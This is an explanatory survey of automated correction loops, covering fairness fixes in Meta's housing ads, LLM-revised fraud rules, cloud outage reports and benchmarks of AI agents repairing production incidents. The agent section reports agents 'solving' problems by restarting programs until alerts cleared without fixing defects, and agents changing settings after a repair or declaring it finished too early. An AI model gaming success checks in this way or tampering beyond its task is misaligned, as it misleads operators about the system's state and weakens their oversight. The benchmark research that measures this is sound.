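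A model retrained on its own output can remain stable. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examined image and text models and found that retraining could make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. Retraining was more stable when the model produced each kind of output as often as it appeared in the training data. For example, if 60% of the blurry animal photos in a training set are labeled "cat", a model that labels every blurry photo "cat" will raise that share to 100% in the next training set, while one that answers "cat" 60% of the time will keep it at 60%.

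### Rules revised by a language model

A newer design leaves the model unchanged and revises a short list of rules around it. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested this design on nine weeks of payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Once a week, a second language model reviews past mistakes and suggests where new rules might help. Ordinary code then builds candidate rules and checks them against known outcomes, which become available after two weeks. It admits at most five new blocking rules. The rules can only block a payment at level 3 or release one at level 4, so a bad rule can't overturn a confident decision.

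The check made a large difference. For comparison, the researchers let a language model keep free-text notes on its past mistakes and read them before each decision, with no check on whether the notes were right. Depending on the model, the share of payments blocked changed as follows:

| Language model | No memory | Unchecked notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 32.2% |
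| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 41.4% |

Only 5% of the payments were fraudulent, so in the last case the system blocked honest payments that made up at least 36% of the total. The researchers deliberately used the least guarded form of note-taking, and a more careful version might have done better. With checked rules, the system based on Sonnet 4.6 blocked 6.1% of payments. It caught 7.3 percentage points more of the fraud than the same system without rules, and its precision was 5.4 points higher.

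The advantage over ordinary retraining was much less certain. Tan and colleagues compared their system with a standard decision-tree model that was retrained monthly and blocked exactly as many payments, and found no statistically significant difference on any of four measures. Their system caught far more of a burst of 206 frauds in the eighth week, but it couldn't have learned from the burst because the outcomes arrived after the test had ended. Most of the gain came from the language model's reading of each customer's recent payments, which needed no correction loop.

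The system can add a blocking rule more easily than it can remove one. Once a rule blocks a type of payment, the system stops receiving outcomes for that type. The software retires a rule only if its recent precision is clearly too low and it also fails a test on older data, to avoid dropping a good rule on too little evidence. A rule that passed the test on older data can therefore apparently stay in force even if it later blocks mostly honest customers.

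The replay may not reveal this, because every payment in it had already passed the company's existing defences and had a known outcome. Payments also stayed in customers' histories even when the new system would have blocked them. In a live system, blocking would change both those histories and the later behaviour of customers and thieves. The update loop was fully automatic in the experiments, whereas in production analysts review disputes and a person can check new rules before they take effect.

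### Deciding whether a repair is worth making

Retraining costs computing time, staff time and some risk, so even an accurate drift alarm is not enough reason to do it. If an update saves b dollars a day for T days and costs c dollars, it pays when

b × T > c

Suppose a bank could spend $6,000 to train and check a new model that would stop four more $100 frauds a day than the old one. The new model would pay for itself after 15 days. If the fraudsters change their methods after ten days, the bank would have done better to keep the old model.

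Casimiro, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Adapting Machine Learning-based Systems via a Probabilistic Model Checking Framework*, built a more elaborate calculation of this kind for card fraud. Their method predicts how much retraining would improve the model, then works out what that improvement would be worth to the whole system. On a public fraud dataset, its decisions were closer to the best possible ones than retraining on a schedule or in response to errors. Predicting the improvement is the difficult part, especially when labels arrive late. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that such decisions have been studied less in medicine than in industry, and that academic researchers lack a systematic science of retraining.

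Testing a repair against doing nothing avoids some of this guesswork, but the model already in service may have influenced the test data. In the intensive-care example, every patient whom the current model flagged has died, so it makes no false positive errors on those records and a better replacement would look worse. The same happens at a bank that labels every blocked application as fraud. When warnings prevent deaths, the current model's successes look like false alarms instead, so a replacement that has learned to ignore those patients can score better. A random holdout of cases that the current model doesn't affect would give a fairer comparison.

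### Rules for models that change after release

Regulators have begun to deal with such updates. In the United States, a company that makes a medical device using AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the agency's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates. It recommends, but doesn't require, that companies set performance criteria in advance and not release an update that fails them. Unless the plan guards against it, an update could still pass its test because earlier use of the device has altered the test records.

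Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses that problem more directly. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The article sets no numerical limit and prescribes no test. Like the FDA, the Act also lets a provider define future changes during the first assessment, so that each change doesn't require a new one.

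Under the EU AI Act, a hospital model generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Software for assessing people's creditworthiness also counts as high-risk, but software for detecting financial fraud is exempt. Article 15(4) therefore probably would not cover the fraud-detection loop that Pombal and colleagues simulated, in which a bank's false positive rate rose to several times its target.

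## Fairness limits enforced automatically

A court order can also set the limit that a correction loop must meet. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which measures who sees each housing ad in the United States and changes the ad's bids when the audience is skewed by sex or estimated race. The VRS is unusually well documented for a live correction loop because Meta published the design, an outside firm checked the figures, and academic researchers tested it with their own ads.

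The system came out of a lawsuit over housing ads. An advertiser may target everyone in a city, but the platform chooses which of those people see the ad, mostly by predicting who will respond. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over this process under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department alleged that Meta deliberately classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected groups differently. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled within a week. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. It also agreed to build a system that would make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser targeted, with court oversight until 27 June 2026.

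### How the loop steers an ad

The loop compares two sets of shares. The *delivery ratio* of a group is its share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one display of the ad. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, that the ad's target audience received in the previous 30 days. A person who uses Facebook all day therefore counts for more in the eligible ratio than one who rarely logs in. The metric is

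variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and the ad's impressions go 0.4 to men and 0.6 to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. (This has nothing to do with variance in statistics, the measure of scatter in the funnel experiment.) Meta knows users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surname and postcode, using census data, and sorts people into four groups.

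Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's own account of the system, explain how it acts on this number. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the candidates compete in an auction, and the system changes a housing ad's bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 4 and a quality score of 1, and its best rival has a total of 6. The housing ad loses 5 to 6 with a bid multiplier of 1 and wins 7 to 6 with a multiplier of 1.5.

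A learned module decides whether to raise the bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the direction of the ad's current skew, for example that women have had too few impressions, but not the user's sex or race. To protect privacy, the training data count impressions by group only in batches, with random noise added. If a batch of 50 impressions goes to 30 women and 20 men while women are under-served, its reward is 30 − 20 = 10, plus noise. The module learns to assign each user a value so that the values in a batch add up to the batch's reward. Over many batches, users whose behaviour resembles that of the under-served group get positive values. In effect, the module learns to predict the group from behaviour, which is hard to avoid if the system is to change who sees the ad.

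Meta trained the module on simulated auctions and then kept it fixed. In live use, software measures the skew, picks the action and changes the bid without human approval. People do the rest. Advertisers declare that an ad is for housing, Meta checks for undeclared housing ads, and engineers set the multipliers.

The module responds only to the direction of the skew, not its size, so the loop makes one fixed change, like the bank that switched its cut-off between 90 and 92. Here the metric is a running total over the ad's life, which limits the swings. After 1,000 impressions split evenly, showing the next 50 only to women raises their share to just 52.4%. The running total also means that the system has to offset an early skew later. If women get 210 of the first 300 impressions, they can get only 290 of the next 700, or 41%, for the ad to end up even.

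Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions. One could only raise bids. In the other, the module's decision to leave a bid alone became an instruction to lower it. They ran both for two weeks on live traffic and counted the ads with a variance above 10%:

| Version | Fall in such ads, by sex | Fall in such ads, by estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

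The result usually took about two weeks to settle, which is a long time for an ad that runs for a few days.

Lowering bids made the system much better at meeting its target, but it works by keeping the ad away from people. A multiplier that raises a bid takes the ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, while one that lowers a bid takes it to the bottom about 85% of the time. The system is therefore better at withholding an ad from the over-served group than at showing it to the under-served group.

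Conflicts between the two fairness goals also tend to reduce delivery. One module for sex and one for race each get one vote, and in a tie the bid is not raised. In the version that lowers bids, a tie therefore appears to lower the bid. If a housing ad has reached too many men and too few Black users, the race module votes to raise the bid for a Black man and the sex module votes against it. The ad becomes less likely to reach him, although he belongs to a group the correction is meant to help.

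Timmaraju and colleagues do not report the number of people reached or the cost to advertisers. Their test shows that the loop changes the metric it targets, but not whether anyone saw more housing ads.

### What the outside reviewer checked

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets. They set a minimum for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is within a given limit, and they rose in stages during 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the department's consent, checks the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions from May to August 2024:

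| Variance limit | Target share of ads | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated every share and got the same numbers to a tenth of a point. But it started from totals that Meta had compiled for each ad, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic more than the underlying counts. Guidehouse tested the earlier steps by having Meta process ten million invented users and 10,000 invented ads, and Meta's sampling and race estimates passed.

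The metric can also be noisy for a single ad. In the exercise, Meta processed the same invented data 30 times, with fresh privacy noise each time. One ad's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%, so it would have met the stricter limit on some runs and failed the looser one on others. The noise largely cancelled out over all the ads, changing the share of ads within 10% by about half a percentage point. It therefore matters little for compliance, but a wrong reading can send an individual ad's bids in the wrong direction.

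In Meta's real data, more ads fell just below the 5% and 10% limits than just above them. This is only weak evidence that the system was tuned to its targets, because if large skews are rarer than small ones, more ads will fall just below any cutoff than just above it.

### Running the same ad with and without correction

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, took measurements that the reviewer did not. They bought ads as ordinary customers and ran two copies of each, one with VRS and one without. Meta's rules require housing ads to be declared, so they used other ads and turned VRS on by labelling one copy of each as housing. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

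The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. Each audience included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, so the researchers could infer a viewer's race from their region. Six ads, two characteristics and three audiences made 36 pairs.

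VRS reduced the racial skew in all 18 pairs, lowering the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less skew by sex to correct, since 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads were already within 5%.

These figures depend on an eligible ratio that only Meta can see. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected ads, which came to 42% Black and 58% white. This is somewhat circular, because the corrected ads are bound to lie close to their own average. If VRS had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix, the estimated variance would still have been small. A separate check makes that unlikely. The researchers uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta found accounts for more of the white ones, which left an audience of about 43% Black and 57% white users, almost exactly the mix the corrected ads reached.

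With VRS, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. These are nearly the same finding, since a fixed budget that reaches 9.8% fewer people costs about 11% more per person. The two copies of each ad ran on different audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so they also faced different competition. The housing label could in principle affect delivery in other ways too. Still, the differences were in the same direction for most of the 36 pairs.

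Meta has extended VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, with no agreed targets. Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as each in turn:

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The correction was much weaker where no court had set a limit. This result comes from one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the strength of the correction depends on the limits Meta has agreed to meet.

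### When both groups lose

A fall in total reach doesn't show that anyone meant to benefit was harmed. Suppose that it costs 1 cent to show an ad to a woman and 1.5 cents to show it to a man, perhaps because more advertisers compete for men, and that the budget is $10. Without correction the platform spends $6 on women and $4 on men:

| | Women reached | Men reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 267 | 867 |
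| Equal numbers, whole budget | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Equal numbers, some bids withheld | 250 | 250 | 500 |

In the second row, 8% fewer people are reached than in the first, but men gain 133 places. A city that wants men to hear about flats might accept this. In the third row, both groups lose. The variance is zero in both corrected rows. Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

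To see which of these had happened, Imana and colleagues examined the six pairs for the hair-product ad, which without correction went mostly to Black users and women. In four pairs (all three comparisons by sex and one of the three by race), both groups lost exposure. In a fifth, one group lost heavily and the other had no matching gain. (The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men, which didn't change their conclusions.) So in most of these pairs, the correction didn't help the group it was meant to help. Six pairs built on one cosmetic ad are too few to estimate a rate for housing ads, where the under-served groups and the prices are different.

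The result fits the design, in which lowering a bid is more reliable than raising one. It also fits earlier simulations by Baumann and colleagues (2024). Imana and colleagues report that in those simulations, fairness rules in ad delivery risked levelling down unless a further rule stopped total impressions from falling. The settlement has no such rule, an objection that Upturn (2025), an American advocacy group, also raises in an explainer that follows the study closely. A floor on total impressions would be a guardrail metric. In the example, it would rule out the third row, and also the second, in which men gain, unless Meta paid part of the extra cost. A floor for each under-served group would distinguish the two cases better, but Meta would need to estimate how many people the uncorrected ad would have reached.

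### Meeting the number without the aim

The settlement made a metric into a legal target, so Goodhart's warning about such targets applies. Imana and colleagues found two ways Meta could meet the target without serving the settlement's purpose.

An ad system can meet a fairness limit without reaching men and women evenly if the limit counts displays instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad for a flat shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance, although 100 men and only one woman have seen it. Repeat displays are common in advertising, so some of this could happen unintentionally. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

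The other is to choose which ads to correct. The target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed a variance of 10%, and every ad counts once, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The researchers estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes impressions. A few of these ads received most of the impressions. Exempting a random 19% of ads would leave about 19% of impressions uncorrected, while exempting the largest 19% would leave 79% uncorrected. Under the 5% limit for race, exempting the largest 39% of ads would leave 90% of impressions uncorrected.

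This shows that a loophole exists but is not evidence that Meta used it. The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against Meta having used the loophole, because ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% limit for race more often (85.5%) than the wider group with at least 300 (83.8%). But privacy noise matters less in larger ads, which could explain the difference, and results for all ads above 1,000 impressions reveal little about ads with a million. Guidehouse receives the impressions for each ad, so it could settle the question by publishing the share of impressions, as well as the share of ads, within each limit.

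### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign under VRS. In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

That result is stronger than prices alone would produce. In the example above, spending $5 on each sex would reach 500 women and 333 men, so men would do better than with no correction but worse than with equal numbers. In the experiment, all the groups generally did better than under VRS. The most likely explanation is that VRS wastes some of the budget, perhaps because its fixed multipliers make it bid too much for some users or because it shows the ad to the same people repeatedly.

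Equal budgets don't guarantee a small variance. In the same example, women would get 60% of the impressions, which puts the ad at the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues offer the method as proof that a cheaper correction is possible, not as a finished replacement. Most advertisers couldn't use it themselves, because they don't know their audience's race and Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by sex or race. Meta would have to apply it for them, with eight budgets if it kept its existing categories of two sexes and four racial groups. It would also have to sort people openly by protected characteristics, which is one of the practices the government sued over, although here the purpose would be to even out delivery.

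### Whether a fairness rule helps later

VRS judges an ad by who sees it, and no part of the loop measures whether anyone finds a home. Research on lending has looked further ahead. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a group's credit scores after a lender adopts a fairness rule. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If the chance of repayment is p, the expected change is

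75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. A lender that loses four dollars on a default for every dollar it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at p = 0.8. If it simply maximises profit, the people it lends to gain points on average.

Now suppose that the disadvantaged group has 100 applicants and the lender has to approve more of them, to match its approval rate in another group:

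| Loans to the group | Average change in score over all 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 people with p = 0.9 | +5.3 |
| The same, and 10 with p = 0.7 | +6.0 |
| The same 10 with p = 0.9, and 30 with p = 0.5 | −6.0 |

A modest correction helps the group, but a large one leaves it worse off than if nobody had received a loan. The approval rates in the last row might still match perfectly. Liu and colleagues prove that equalizing approval rates, either overall or among people who would repay, can raise or lower a group's scores, depending on how the scores are distributed. They also find that fairness rules do better when the lender's data underestimate the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, because many of the extra borrowers are then safer than they look. These results assume that credit scores are the right measure of welfare, but someone who used a loan to keep a job might be better off even with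 a lower score.

That analysis covers one round of lending. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) simulated many rounds and found that a fairness rule enforced at every step can still be violated over the whole period. Suppose a lender approves the same share of creditworthy applicants from both groups each month, 50% in the first month and 90% in the second. If group A has 100 such applicants in the first month and 20 in the second, and group B has 20 and then 100, the lender approves 57% of A's creditworthy applicants over the two months and 83% of B's. A monitor that keeps a running total, as VRS does for each ad, would detect this gap, but one that starts afresh each month would not. The period over which designers choose to measure fairness therefore determines which group the loop's corrections are meant to help.

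### Fairness drift and correction at run time

A model can also become less fair without any change to its code, an effect known as fairness drift. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predicted readmission, death and pneumonia after surgery at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, in a set of about 1.7 million operations. Performance gaps between groups changed over time in both the original and updated models.

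Updating the model closed some fairness gaps that had drifted but widened others, and it sometimes disturbed gaps that had been stable. One would expect this, because the updates were meant to maintain a single measure of performance over all patients. A hospital that retrains automatically whenever accuracy falls could restore overall accuracy while making the model worse for a minority of patients.

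Adding an alarm for each gap would again cause false alarms from noise. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients in every group, and a hospital has 400 patients from a minority group each quarter and many more from the majority. The measured gap in accuracy then has a standard error of about two percentage points. An alarm set at three points would sound about once every eight quarters and trigger automatic retraining to correct a gap that doesn't exist.

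*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that leaves a model unchanged but monitors its decisions and overrides some as they are made, so that a fairness limit holds at the end of a fixed number of cases. The software uses estimates of who will arrive next to look for the least disruptive set of overrides that meets the limit. One version guarantees the result over the chosen period, unlike VRS, whose targets allow exceptions.

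The guarantee limits the gap between the groups but doesn't protect the welfare of either. Suppose a lender has 50 applicants from each of two groups and approves 25 from group A and 18 from group B, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the limit is 10 points, the shield can meet it exactly by approving two more people from B or rejecting two more from A. If the lender enters its own expected losses as the cost of an override, rejecting two people may well be cheaper than lending to two more, and the cheapest way to meet the limit is then levelling down. The fairness limit alone doesn't distinguish between the two choices, so designers who want to prevent levelling down have to forbid overrides that turn an approval into a refusal, or penalize them heavily.

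## Incident reports from automated infrastructure

Outsiders could test Meta's ad system because anyone can buy an ad. Most automatic correction happens inside companies' networks, and outsiders usually learn of it only after a failure so bad that the operator publishes a report. Reports from Amazon, Facebook and Cloudflare each describe how routine automation caused or prolonged a large outage. Only Cloudflare's outage involved a machine-learning model, and no alarm had triggered the software that caused that outage. Newer evidence concerns AI agents, which choose and carry out repairs themselves.

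### Health checks at Amazon Web Services

On the night of 19 October 2025, many services in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trouble to DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and to the software that updates its entries for a database called DynamoDB. One program regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive the database's traffic. (A load balancer spreads requests over many servers.) Three copies of a second program, called enactors, carry out the plans independently, so that the service keeps working if one fails.

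Just before midnight, two enactors collided:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program wrote many newer plans, and another enactor applied the latest.
3. The slow enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The fast enactor ran its usual clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force.

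The database now had no addresses, and no enactor could repair the record. Engineers restored it by 2:25 AM Pacific time. The failure was a direct conflict, like those in mobile networks, in which two programs change the same setting. It could happen only because AWS had added redundant enactors for safety.

During the outage, many of AWS's physical servers lost their registration with the software that manages them. When the database returned, the software tried to re-register them all, but this took so long that the new registrations expired and went back into the queue. Engineers ended this metastable failure by limiting new work and restarting machines. New servers could start again by 5:28 AM, but the software that sends each one its network settings then fell behind.

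A separate system, the remediation loop, regularly tests the load balancers' machines, takes those that fail out of service and returns them when they pass. That morning it was testing new servers whose network settings had not fully arrived. Some healthy machines alternately failed and passed the tests, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. The extra work slowed the testing system, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Some applications no longer had enough capacity to handle their traffic.

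Customers had connection errors from 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM, so for four and a half hours the region's load balancers would not have failed over automatically if a group of data centres had really failed.

The false readings also affected Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks triggered the termination of Lambda servers. Because of the same incident, AWS was still having trouble starting new servers, so parts of Lambda ran short until 11:27. The shortage also affected Redshift, a data-analysis service, although no false reading was involved. Redshift's software replaces machines whose security credentials have expired. With no new machines available, the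 replacements stalled halfway and left customers' databases unusable, some of them until four the next morning.

Of the three incidents, the AWS one is most like a model monitor that triggers a repair. Software took a measurement, compared it with a pass mark, acted and measured again, without human approval. But the metric was whether a machine answered a test, and no predictive model was involved. The readings at first fluctuated on their own, unlike in the case of the bank's alternating cut-off, where each correction changed the next reading. The loop then turned these fluctuations into swings in capacity. The closest equivalent for a model would be a monitor that measures a new version's accuracy before its input data have finished loading, and rolls the version back.

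AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. Suppose an application needs 150 servers and has 100 in each of three data centres. If false readings remove two data centres, the remaining 100 servers can handle only two thirds of the traffic. A limit of one data centre would leave 200 servers working, which is enough. But if two data centres have really failed, the limit would keep one failed data centre in service, where it would receive half the traffic, so half of all requests would fail instead of a third.

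### A configuration checker at Facebook

In September 2010 Facebook was down for about two and a half hours, its worst outage in more than four years. Facebook's *More details on today's outage* (2010) attributes the outage to an automatic system for correcting settings. Software on each machine checked the machine's cached settings and replaced any invalid ones with copies from a central store.

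That day, someone changed the central copy of one setting to a value that the software treated as invalid. Every machine rejected the value and queried the databases for a replacement, but received the same bad value. The databases received hundreds of thousands of queries a second and began to return errors. The software treated each error as another invalid setting and deleted the cached copy, which led to another query. The queries therefore continued after engineers had corrected the original value. Facebook had to turn off the whole site to stop them, then let people back gradually.

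This was a loop of checking and repair, but it involved no model, and it tested whether a value was valid instead of comparing a metric with a limit. Two of its flaws could easily occur in a model's loop. Its design relied on the replacement being better than the original, an assumption that Rauba and colleagues criticise in automatic retraining. The software also treated a failure to measure as a bad measurement. If the bank's monitor couldn't reach the database of disputed payments and recorded a precision of zero, the loop might start retraining, and the training job would send more queries to the struggling database.

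### A model's input file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. One of its machine-learning models gives every request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated visitors. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. Software rebuilds this file from a database every five minutes and sends it to the whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

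At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed who could see certain tables in that database. The query that builds the file did not specify which set of tables to read, so it now returned duplicate entries. The model used about 60 features, and the software that read the file had room for 200. The new file had more than 200, and the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when reading it. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

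The change had reached only part of the database cluster, so the new file produced every five minutes was good or bad depending on where the query ran, and the network alternately recovered and failed. Once the change reached the whole cluster, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so staff at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They had a good file in place by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

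Intermittent recovery also makes it hard to test a remedy. Suppose half of the cluster has the change and an engineer tries a remedy that has no effect. The next file is good half the time, so the remedy appears to work half the time, and a quarter of the time it still appears to work ten minutes later. Cloudflare confirms that the fluctuation confused the diagnosis, but its report doesn't show how much of the three-hour delay this caused.

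A second kind of masking affected customers on the older version of the traffic software, which gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing. Websites that blocked suspected bots therefore turned away real visitors, and a monitor that counted only error pages would not have detected this. At 13:05 engineers temporarily switched two services to an older version, which reduced the damage even though that version had the same fault. The diagnostic tools automatically attached extra information to each error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow the network.

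The explanation of the cause comes only from Cloudflare, but *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, recorded the same error pages from outside and linked them to the bot-detection feature.

The Cloudflare incident involved a live model and a fully automatic update, but the update ran on a schedule. No metric crossed an alarm threshold, and the update was not an attempted repair. The incident is therefore evidence about masking, not about thresholds. Each good file restored service but left the fault in the database. Scheduled retraining could have the same effect if some runs used corrupt data and others did not. This could happen, for instance, at the company in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* that started a new training run every few hours. Cloudflare's remedies include checking its own files as strictly as customers' files and adding more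 switches that turn a feature off everywhere at once.

### AI agents on call

The software in these incidents followed fixed rules. An AI agent is a language model with tools for reading logs and running commands, so it can choose a different repair each time. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares putting such agents on call to automating a control system with extremely complex software as the controller. Such a controller has no fixed gain, so engineers can't calculate in advance how strongly it will respond to an alarm, or be sure it will respond the same way twice.

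In many companies the agent investigates and a person decides. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at Amazon about a live language model whose answers were stalling. An agent wrote a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call chose what to do. Almost 97% of that agent's tool calls only read data. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, supports this division of work in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* because language models are extremely good at reading logs but still mistake correlation for causation. Google's *AI in SRE* describes nightly tests that agents have to pass and limits on what they may do in live systems.

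In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 problems to repair unaided in realistic test systems. The agents repaired between 40% and 79% of them, depending on the agent and the language model. Even after a wrong diagnosis, they succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, sometimes because they recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy. In the metastable failures, no agent identified both interacting causes.

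Such scores depend on what counts as a repair. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, an agent could "solve" eight of 18 problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect. An operator who judged agents by cleared alerts would reward them for hiding defects.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. After the agent declared the repair finished, software watched the system under traffic for three minutes. It also restarted the repaired service or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed forbidden settings. The researchers ran 3,000 trials with recent models on 20 tasks, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

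Agents often found the right repair and still failed. In 1,638 trials the agent took every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of these passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent had gone on changing settings:

| After the full repair | Trials | Passed |
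|---|---|---|
| No further change | 638 | 70% |
| Further changes | 931 | 53% |

This looks like Deming's tampering, where someone adjusts a process already on target. Difficult tasks probably also prompt more changes, so the table may overstate the harm. In 782 of the 1,948 failures, the repair was in place when the agent finished but failed after a restart or when the trigger recurred. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate by only about five percentage points and more than doubled the cost.

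Real faults can also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran about 60 faults in an hour, with about six active at a time, and called the agent every two minutes. Depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active, and a simple program with fixed rules did as well on this measure as any agent.

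The schedule explains much of that result. Faults lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the few successful repairs typically took seven to thirteen. The tests also used relatively cheap models. In a shorter run with only five faults, one agent handled about 17% from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

Tian and colleagues also compared each method with doing nothing. In seven of 19 combinations of method and model, users had worse service than with no intervention. The worst combination increased the disruption by half, but the same method with a different language model reduced it by 6.5%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

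None of these three benchmarks includes human results on the same tasks. Fu and colleagues cite one comparison on database faults, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

An operator who can't trust every repair can try to make bad ones reversible. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents around this idea. It measures how bad the current state is by a weighted sum:

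severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Before a repair, the system records the current state. The agent may then run up to 20 commands, and the software measures severity again. If the figure is no higher than before, the repair stands. If it is higher, the software restores the recorded state and the agent can try something else. Severity may rise during a repair, as in these examples from Chen and colleagues:

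| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving work off a machine | 12, 18, 9 | Kept |
| Installing an upgrade | 15, 22, 11 | Kept |
| Installing a faulty version | 15, 24, 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

STRATUS solved nine of 13 test problems when it could undo failed repairs and try again, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs seem to have left the system in a state that later attempts could rarely fix. The test was small and used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so the benefit of undoing repairs could differ with current models.

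Chen and colleagues prove that a repair never leaves severity higher than it started, under the strong assumptions that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file instead of deleting it. It still can't undo some effects. For example, a bank can restore an old cut-off but can't recall the fraudulent payments that went through in the meantime.

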